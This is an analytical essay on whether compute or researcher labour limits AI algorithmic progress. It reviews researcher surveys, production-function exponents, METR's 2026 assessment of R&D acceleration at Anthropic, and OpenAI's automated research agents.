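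Export rules have changed several times since then, and each change offers a partial experiment. In November 2026 Washington announced that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions should affect labs with large chip stockpiles later than other labs, so researchers could compare how fast the two groups' algorithms improve over the next year or two. The comparison would be imperfect because the best-run labs probably planned ahead and stockpiled more, and because the groups will keep copying each other's published methods. The loss of compute would also have to be large enough to have a noticeable effect. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that tighter limits on chips and distillation could put Chinese models as much as nine months behind their competitors. But a wider gap in capability would not by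 itself refute the scarcity argument, because the labs would also have less compute for their final training runs. Researchers would need to compare old and new training methods at the same amount of training compute, and so far only the labs can do that.

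## What researchers say limits their work

Several groups have interviewed or surveyed researchers at AI labs about what holds up their experiments, and the answers depend a lot on the question. Researchers who imagine a lab with almost unlimited AI staff mostly expect it to run short of compute. When they describe their own work, they talk mainly about writing and fixing code, and when they explain why a project succeeded, they tend to credit skilled people.

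### A lab with 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each employee at their company. Each copy would have the original's skills and think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much labour. The copies would run on additional chips, and compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

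The researchers estimated how fast AI would progress at this company. Their answers ranged from 3 years of normal progress in 2 years to 60 years of normal progress in 3. Forethought summarises this as 2 to 20 times the normal pace, and the researchers stressed how unsure they were. Most of them said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run.

A 900-fold increase in labour would make nearly any other input scarce, so the scenario almost guarantees that answer, and the interviews are weak evidence about a lab with human staff. "Time to run" also covers two different limits, a shortage of chips and the serial time an experiment needs however many chips a lab has. One researcher did say that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Forethought found all five interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast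 progress.

### What takes up the time

For Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers about their day-to-day work. Four had helped develop or evaluate large language models, and three worked or had recently worked at big industry labs.

All eight researchers said that engineering and debugging take a lot of time. One estimated that debugging, counted as everything after the code first fails, takes about 70% of coding time. Another had spent at least a month implementing different versions of one component, and thought that an AI agent able to run well-defined experiments would automate 60% of the job. Six emphasised that choosing what to test is extremely important, though by their descriptions it takes little time. The time a task takes is therefore a poor guide to how much it limits research. A team might gain far more from planning better in the same few hours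 than from planning for twice as long.

Compute came up less often. Three of the eight researchers thought it might hold back the automation of research, because labs might prefer to use spare chips for experiments and larger models instead of agents. Those who worked on large training runs said organising them was significant work in itself, and one kept a meticulous spreadsheet of jobs. Those who ran small experiments barely mentioned compute.

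These interviews took place before labs used coding agents widely. If agents now do much of the engineering, the limit may have moved to planning or compute. Epoch AI has since listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current AI automates each, which could help identify the current limit.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report a larger set of interviews, from August and September 2025, in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, of whom 11 worked or had worked at frontier labs. In 11 interviews, compute came up as a possible obstacle to AI that automates AI research; data came up in 5. One researcher at a frontier lab instead pointed to "human time, which currently is a very key constraint on progress".

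Fifteen of the 25 respondents distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to have more trouble with the first. Two thought that generating many ideas is easy and the real difficulty is telling good ones from bad. The counts cover only what people thought to mention, so someone who didn't mention compute may still consider it important. Field also devised the categories alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way.

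### A survey that put talent first

The largest survey, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), found that talent and data were bigger obstacles than compute. It collected 410 complete and 123 partial responses from American AI researchers in 2022. Ninety per cent said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills was very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their project's budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute.

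In the two years before the survey, respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Although 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that ran the survey, concluded that researchers are "not primarily or exclusively constrained by compute access".

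Two thirds of those who completed the survey were academics, and many worked in areas such as robotics and computer vision. They answered before ChatGPT came out. The people who already used the most compute were also the most worried about getting enough, and this exception to the general result matters more for frontier labs. Some kinds of research may need more compute, or researchers may think of more uses for chips once they have them.

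### Turning an answer into an exponent

It is more useful to ask how much faster or slower research would go with a different amount of compute. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a lab that keeps its staff and multiplies its experiment compute by *c* changes its research speed by a factor *s* = *c*^*w*. One answer is then enough to work out the exponent:

$$w = \frac{\ln s}{\ln c}$$

Greenblatt, who devised the comparison of slow and fast companies, expects that cutting a lab's compute to a fifth would make algorithmic progress about half as fast, given the same human researchers. Here *s* is 1/2 and *c* is 1/5, so *w* is 0.43, which means ten times the compute would make research 2.7 times as fast. Greenblatt reached the halving estimate partly by assuming a Cobb-Douglas model with an exponent of about 0.5, so it is an informed judgement, not a measurement. If AI did all the research, Greenblatt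 expects the same cut would slow progress about 3.5-fold, because the lab would lose researchers as well as experiments.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to their AI 2027 scenario, used two informal polls. Six AI safety researchers answered one on Slack, and 185 people answered the other on Twitter. The table shows the exponent that each answer implies.

| Who answered | Change in compute | Research speed | Implied exponent |
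|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers (median) | 10 times as much | 1.18 times | 0.07 |
| Safety researchers (median) | a tenth | 0.6 times | 0.22 |
| Twitter users (median) | 10 times as much | 1.2 to 2 times | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, for frontier researchers | a tenth | 0.4 times | 0.40 |
| Greenblatt | a fifth | 0.5 times | 0.43 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the safety researchers' figure of 0.6 to 0.4 because frontier research probably depends more on compute. They acknowledge that this adjustment, which nearly doubles the exponent, is speculative. They then extended the 0.4 figure to a thirtyfold cut in compute, which would leave research at 22% of its normal speed. People who think 30 times faster have only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own thinking, so they would make progress 30 × 0.22 times as fast, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round to 7. Rounding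 to 7 implies an exponent of 0.43 instead of 0.40. The match with Greenblatt's figure is less impressive than it looks because neither number comes directly from people who work at frontier labs.

They also guess that a lab's best team would work only about 1.5 times as fast if it got all the lab's compute instead of a fifth of it, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. That gives an exponent of 0.25, but their numbers are rough and seem compatible with anything from 0.2 to 0.5.

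The safety researchers expected to lose much more from a tenfold cut in compute than they would gain from a tenfold increase, which is the pattern complementary inputs produce. The constant-elasticity function fits both medians if *ρ* is about −0.6 and compute has a weight of about 0.12. Six people are too few to settle the value of *ρ*, but asking a few hundred researchers at frontier labs pairs of questions like these would be cheap and quite informative.

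Every exponent in the table is above zero, so every respondent has a reason to want more compute. Even with an exponent of 0.07, ten times the compute makes research 18% faster, and few researchers would turn that down if they didn't have to pay for it. A researcher who asks for more compute is therefore only saying that it would help. To show that compute is the main limit, the researcher would also have to say how much more it would help than another good colleague or an extra month.

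### How much the best researchers add

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people than if everyone were as good as its median employee. The median answer was 6.25 times, higher than the 4 times Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected.

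Nearly two thirds of this gap, in multiplicative terms, comes from research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. When the comparison excluded engineering skill and covered only taste, the median answer was a factor of 3.25.

Better research taste can speed up research even if every experiment takes as long as before. Suppose coding and running experiments take up half of a team's time and nothing can shorten them. Planning faster could at most double the team's pace, but choosing experiments that were each three times as valuable would triple it. On this account, taste makes chips more productive, so a lab with good judgement needs less compute to make the same progress but also gains more from any compute it adds.

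With an exponent of 0.43, a lab staffed by median researchers would need about 70 times its compute to match a sixfold gain from talent. That comparison overstates how much a lab could gain from talent, because real labs already have some top researchers and no company can fill every post with people as good as its best. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that going from today's mix to a staff of only top researchers would make research 2.5 times as fast, which is about the gain from eight times the compute. At recent growth rates, a lab's compute grows eightfold in perhaps two years, but nobody knows how to produce thousands of top researchers in that time.

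Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks cites this survey as a reason to distrust estimates of *ρ* from other industries, which measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. The objection is sound, but the survey is a weak basis for a numerical estimate. Its eight respondents were friends of the people who ran it, and they were guessing about a situation none of them had seen. They may also have credited star researchers with results that were partly due to luck, or to the larger share of chips that managers give to people they trust.

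Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates are also higher than those from Forethought's interviews. They estimate that 30 times the thinking speed gives a sevenfold gain and 30 times as many workers a further threefold gain, or 21-fold in total. The five researchers who considered nearly the same scenario gave an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this to 10, because the question was about AI progress as a whole and roughly half of that comes from larger training runs, but the result is still only about half their own estimate.

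### Sutskever's case for ideas

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, argues that good ideas have become scarcer than the compute to test them. "There are more companies than ideas by quite a bit," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He thinks making models bigger worked so well that every company started doing it.

Sutskever says research can be limited by a lack of ideas or by a lack of the means to carry them out, which include compute and engineering. In the 1990s, he says, some researchers had good ideas but could only run demonstrations too small to convince anyone. He says compute has since grown so much that researchers may not need much more of it to prove an idea. AlexNet took two chips, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 chips from 2017, which he equates to about two of today's.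 He says OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was arguably not especially compute-heavy either.

Sutskever chose these examples himself, and they are famous successes. Barnett's catalogue supports his point about the Transformer, but the 2024 innovations it lists took far more compute. Sutskever also concedes that more compute helps a company build the best system, especially when its rivals are all working within the same paradigm. This applies to much of what frontier labs do. A lab needs many careful comparisons to find another 1.2-fold improvement in a mature recipe, though it may need only a few if it has found something as good as the Transformer.

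Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard design only after people had validated it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI could find the next Transformer among, say, 50 ideas without a frontier lab's compute. Sutskever answered that SSI had raised $3 billion and that its compute disadvantage in research was smaller than people might think, because its rivals use much of their compute to serve customers and spread the rest over many projects. When Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, companies like OpenAI spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, Sutskever replied that "it's a question of what you do with it."

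He has an obvious interest in this view, since SSI has far less money than OpenAI and needs investors and recruits to believe it can still win. People who blame a shortage of chips often stand to gain from their view too. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek blamed the shortage while he was raising money, though Justin Lin, then at Alibaba's Qwen, said much the same at a conference. The researchers who spoke to Forethought were anonymous and so had less to gain, but one of them was glad to hear that others expected a compute bottleneck, because the alternative sounded "terrifying".

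Sutskever and the researchers with a backlog can both be right. A lab may have a long backlog of variations on its current recipe to test and no idea for a better recipe. More chips would shorten the backlog, and the lab would make steady progress without getting closer to a new paradigm.

### Getting more from the same chips

Forethought's interviewers also asked the five researchers how much research would speed up if the AI workforce used compute better. The table gives their answers as multiples of today's speed. The estimates for bugs, design and smaller tests cover only the experimental part of a project.

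| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller tests where possible | Better allocation of staff and chips | Overall pace in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5–3 |
| 2 | 1.5–2 | less than from no bugs | more than from no bugs | about as much as from no bugs | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 10–100 | 20 |
| 4 | 2–5 | 2–5 | "massively" faster | little effect | 2.5–10 |
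| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 | 1.05 | 3–10 |

The researchers disagree with one another, and some gave inconsistent estimates. Researcher 3's four gains multiply to at least 400, but he or she expected overall progress to be only 20 times as fast. Researcher 5's gains multiply to about 1.5, well below his or her overall estimate. Multiplying the gains is bound to mislead because some of them overlap. For example, a smaller test also wastes less when it has a bug. The overall estimates are probably more reliable.

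**Fewer bugs.** Reinforcement learning code is especially prone to bugs, but they waste little time in large runs because researchers usually find them in smaller runs first. One researcher also wanted to count it as a bug when someone runs an experiment and realises only afterwards that it couldn't have answered a useful question. Avoiding those mistakes would save far more compute than avoiding coding errors.

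**Early stopping.** Kokotajlo and Lifland write that even medium-sized experiments at frontier companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. Someone watching could fix a failure at once, or end the run as soon as the result was clear. They guess that watching runs, checking code beforehand and keeping chips busier would together speed up research by a factor of 1.2 to 2 if a lab had plenty of AI engineers.

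Small experiments are already standard, and the time spent writing the code usually costs more than the chips, so faster coding would allow many more of them. But small experiments don't help with methods that work only in large models. One of Forethought's researchers gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for a model like GPT-2. For such methods, the best a researcher can do is find the smallest model in which the method still has an effect.

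**Choosing what to run.** One researcher thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a lab that picked better could gain a lot. Another thought that competent people already choose nearly as well as the noise in the results allows. This disagreement matters more than the others because it is about how much research taste is worth. If the second researcher is right, the 3.25-fold gap between the best and the median is hard to explain.

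A lab that halves the compute each experiment needs can run twice as many experiments, as it could by doubling its chips. If research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.43, either change makes research about 1.35 times as fast. Labs can also move towards work that needs little compute. One researcher described fine-tuning, in which a lab trains an existing model a little further for a particular use, as limited more by talent than by compute. The researcher expected a lab with abundant labour to fine-tune many more specialised models.

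## Evidence from inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Most of these researchers were imagining a lab with far more labour than their own. In 2026 AI agents began to supply some of that labour, which made it possible to check their guesses. If compute is the main constraint, a lab whose staff get much more done should improve its algorithms only a little faster, because it won't have enough chips to test the extra ideas. If compute matters less, progress should speed up nearly as much as the work does.

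In the economic models that weight compute and researchers equally, ten times the labour with no extra compute for experiments makes research from 3.2 times as fast (Cobb-Douglas) to no faster (perfect complements). Three measurements from the same lab are needed to distinguish these cases: how much more work its researchers do, how much faster its algorithms improve, and how much extra compute its experiments get.

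### How much more researchers get done

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise the useful work of a lab's researchers. Greenblatt gives a strict definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The uplift is *X* if managers would be equally happy with the AI tools or with no AI and everyone at the company working *X* times as fast, including in meetings. A threefold uplift in this sense is worth much more than tripling the staff, and it is not the same as agents writing two thirds of the code.

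Staff surveys are the easiest way to estimate uplift, but they are unreliable. In March 2026, the median respondent at Anthropic said that AI had raised output fourfold. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that its small sample, framing and coarse answer options made it weak evidence about risk. In METR's own survey (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. With AI, people quickly finish many tasks that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do.

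Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated uplift from code output instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas model gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

The estimated uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 across a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, people will have shifted time from coding to other work, so AI must have made them more than 20 times as fast at coding to produce that much code. If code is a good replacement, people will have spent more time coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same output.

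The eightfold figure is easier to doubt than the model, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and people may ask it for tools they barely need. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as human code, a version of the model in which AI helps less with important code gives an uplift of about 2. Kwa estimates roughly 2.5. Greenblatt guessed only 1.55 for Claude Mythos Preview, the AI model Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April.

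### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

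The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, and argues that the results from released models alone could reflect a single jump.

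The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that it covers only errors in the models' scores. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these analyses fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either the benchmarks understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. An unusually slow period before October 2025 could also make the later speed-up look bigger. That would fit nostalgebraist's suggestion of a late, one-time gain from reasoning training.

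METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident only in ruling out training compute as a cause, because it had not grown faster than before.

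Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. The redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks it considered, the parts that would have been most useful for judging whether compute limits discovery. METR reported no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, but it was not confident of that.

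### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

Training compute kept growing at its usual rate, so compute multipliers, the other part of effective compute, must have grown more than twice as fast as usual to double the overall pace. If multipliers normally account for two thirds of progress, they must have grown 2.5 times as fast, and if they account for half, 3 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because METR's doubling is uncertain and AI may not explain all of it.

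Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas model with equal exponents for labour and experiment compute. If experiment compute stays on its old path, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a 2- to 3-fold increase in pace requires a 4- to 9-fold increase in labour.

That would be enough only on the first day, because ideas get harder to find and the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra allows for several months of this and estimates that the uplift would need to be roughly tenfold, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

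Greenblatt's version uses slightly different numbers:

$$s = \tfrac{2}{3}\,U^{0.55}X^{0.45} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

*s* is the pace of AI progress compared with normal, *U* is the labour uplift, and *X* is experiment compute as a multiple of what the lab would have had on its usual trend. The final 1/3 is the contribution from larger training runs. If *X* is 1, doubling the pace requires a labour uplift of 5.3. The table applies the formula to METR's other estimates, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

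| Pace of AI progress | Pace of growth in multipliers | Labour uplift needed with no extra experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 |
| 1.9 times | 2.4 times | 4.7 |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 5.3 |
| 2.8 times | 3.7 times | 11 |

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling the pace requires an uplift of only 3.7 if the exponent is 0.7, but 21 if it is 0.3.

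Neither calculation tests whether compute limits research, because both depend on an assumption about how much it does. A test needs a separate measurement of uplift. Cotra points out that the tenfold figure is close to the estimate by Anthropic's staff that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But that estimate comes from informal Slack polls answered with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

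The earlier estimates suggest a correction to the staff's 12-fold figure. In the spring, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, while Kwa estimated 2.5 and Greenblatt 1.55. If staff still exaggerate by the same factor, the true uplift is now about 5 to 7.5. With a doubled pace and no extra compute for experiments, that implies an exponent on labour between 0.45 and 0.6. The 1.4-fold estimate implies an exponent of only 0.2 to 0.3, which would mean that most of the extra work was lost to the shortage of compute. The result therefore depends most on the choice of comparison group for one benchmark index.

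Anthropic's view in April was closer to that second case. It estimated that AI help would double its overall pace of progress only if the uplift to labour were about forty times, ten times what staff then reported. That implies an exponent of about 0.25. Six months later, METR found that the pace had roughly doubled, while staff claimed an uplift of only 12 times. Unless something other than AI caused much of the speedup, Anthropic had overestimated how much compute would hold its researchers back.

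Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the same facts as evidence against the most extreme bottleneck view, on which extra labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. Progress sped up even though training compute did not grow faster. This is little evidence for or against the milder view Davidson favours, that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. In a first version six days earlier, Davidson wrote that the result ruled out the extreme view. The later wording is better because the evidence concerns training compute, while the extreme view is mostly about compute for experiments.

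### Whether AI or chips deserve the credit

METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, so growth in experiment compute could still have sped up. If it did, Anthropic gained both labour and experiment compute, and its speed-up is much weaker evidence of what labour can do alone.

Tadepalli argues that a sensible lab would have done this, since experiment compute is more valuable when there are more ideas to test. In Greenblatt's model, if the price of compute stays the same and the uplift is *K*, the lab gains by adding experiment compute until that too has risen *K*-fold. Labour then multiplies the pace of discovery by *K* to the power 0.55, and compute multiplies it by *K* to the power 0.45. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%.

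METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that 80% also includes the effect of extra research compute, AI accounts for 44% of the total acceleration and the extra compute for 36%. The other 20% remains unexplained.

This also makes the numbers more believable. If researchers and compute both increase 2.5-fold relative to their usual trends, progress doubles without anyone being five or ten times as productive. The difference grows with time. The table uses the growth model for ideas with *λ* and *β* both equal to 1, for a lab whose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and now improves fast enough to double the overall pace of progress.

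| Time since the speed-up began | Labour uplift needed with compute on its usual trend | Labour uplift needed with experiment compute raised to match |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 months | 11 | 3.8 |
| 6 months | 24 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 106 | 13 |

The figures in the middle column become implausible after a year. Matching compute helps, but a lab would also need 13 times as much experiment compute as its usual growth would have provided. So it is likely that either ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than this model assumes, or some change made them easier to find. Davidson suspects the second, at least for late 2025, because METR thinks factors other than AI contributed then.

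### Testing the price and the speed

Tadepalli's split assumes the lab can get extra compute at a steady price. If each further chip costs more than the last, a lab buys fewer, and AI deserves more of the credit. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of extra compute grows about 2.5-fold with every doubling. In Greenblatt's model, that 80% is a share of the joint effect of AI and compute. If a fifth of the acceleration has other causes, AI's share of the total is only about 64%.

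Rental prices have risen far more slowly than that, by about 30% in 2026, while Anthropic's compute spending grew several times over. But a lab that can't rent chips soon enough has to divert them from serving customers, which costs far more than renting. By the figures given earlier, Anthropic earned at least about six dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute for customers in the second quarter of 2026. Managers would need to expect a great deal from an experiment to give up that revenue.

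Tadepalli also assumes that Anthropic could adjust its experiment compute within the year. AI would get 80% of the joint credit only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment, in proportional terms. With a fivefold uplift, for instance, it would have raised experiment compute to about 1.6 times its trend instead of 5 times. Such slowness would shock Tadepalli, because labs worry about compute allocation every month.

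Anthropic's spending suggests that the adjustment was that small. According to You, its compute bill was $433 million in 2023 and reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, about six times the 2025 total. The old trend of fourfold growth a year would have produced a nearly fivefold rise over the same months, so spending was only about a quarter above trend. If research also took a larger share, as the earlier figures may indicate, research compute may have been up to 1.5 times its trend. In Greenblatt's model, that would account for 10–20% of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, well short of 45%.

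The spending figures are inconclusive because they come from different sources and include rising prices, and because Anthropic may have moved chips to experiments from other kinds of research. Any large transfer is unlikely to have come from final training runs if they use as small a share of Anthropic's research compute as they did of OpenAI's in 2024. Growth might also have slowed without AI tools, in which case staying on trend was itself a response to them.

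METR's 80% could also hold if labour had a much larger exponent, around 0.9, but labs' budgets suggest a smaller one. On the estimate given earlier, compute was at least 59% of Anthropic's research spending in 2025, so a cost-minimising lab would have a labour exponent of 0.41 or less.

Part of the disagreement may be about how to assign credit. According to Barlark, Tadepalli charitably reads METR as crediting AI with the extra compute too, because the compute was worth buying only once AI had made researchers faster. Suppose labour and experiment compute are both 2.5 times their usual level and the pace of progress is 2 times its usual level. Without the AI tools the pace would fall to 1.3 times, and without the extra chips it would fall to 1.4 times. Each removal loses more than half of the gain, so there is no natural way to divide the credit between the two.

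According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubled pace of progress, but the doubling counts only if it is plausibly due to AI and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Tadepalli concludes that rules restricting research compute would work better than METR's figure implies. That conclusion holds even with a smaller estimate of what compute has contributed so far, because with an exponent of 0.45, halving a lab's experiment compute would slow its algorithmic progress by about 27%, whatever caused the recent speed-up.

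Monthly figures for experiment compute, with training runs counted separately, would resolve most of this. METR saw data on training compute, but the public version does not include those monthly figures. A planned check on how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety would have partly filled the gap, but Anthropic dropped it midway through the assessment.

### What OpenAI's agents do well and badly

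OpenAI has published more about individual tasks and less about the overall pace. In September it announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, adds that by the company's count agents do three days' work for every day a human researcher works. That isn't a fourfold uplift in Greenblatt's sense, since much of the agents' work may be less valuable than the researchers' work.

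In the November update, OpenAI estimates that in October agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models.

To see what these rates mean in practice, suppose a task takes three hours by hand, explaining it to an agent and checking the result together take half an hour, and the researcher does the whole task whenever the agent fails.

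| Tasks | Agents' success rate | Average researcher time per three-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.1 hours |
| Two- to four-hour tasks, October | 46% | 2.1 hours |
| Two- to four-hour tasks, March | 23% | 2.8 hours |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% | 2.8 hours |

The rise from March to October would have increased the time saved by delegating such a task from almost nothing to nearly a third. The rates cover only the tasks people chose to hand over, so agents would probably do worse on the rest. A failed attempt may still contain useful work, which the example leaves out.

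Agents that are good at monitoring runs also save compute. An agent that stops a broken run at midnight frees hardware that would otherwise be tied up until morning. In that case, extra labour reduces the need for compute, as the more optimistic economic models assume it can.

The agents also use compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At $2 per chip-hour, $2,400 would rent about 50 H100s for 24 hours. The cost to OpenAI is lower, because list prices include its profit margin. At Anthropic, AI-driven research took about 12% of R&D compute in the one week for which it has published a figure. This suggests that agents compete with experiments for chips but don't yet crowd them out.

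### Where the work now waits

Nearly everyone Owen interviewed in 2024 said that writing code was the slow part. METR's interviews suggest that this has changed at Anthropic. Brinsa reports that one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Barlark quotes another who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

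The six-week chain of experiments described earlier shows why both would matter next. People's work took 18 of its 42 days. An uplift of 5.3 would cut that work to about three and a half days, but the training runs would take as long as before, so the whole chain would get only 1.5 times faster. To make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, the lab would also have to make about 1.6 times as much progress in the time the shortened chain takes, either by running more chains side by side or by choosing better experiments.

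Running more chains requires more chips. Anthropic's compute per employee was already growing by roughly 40% a year, which could supply much of the increase, provided the experiments don't get larger. Choosing better experiments is harder to automate. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life". At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.
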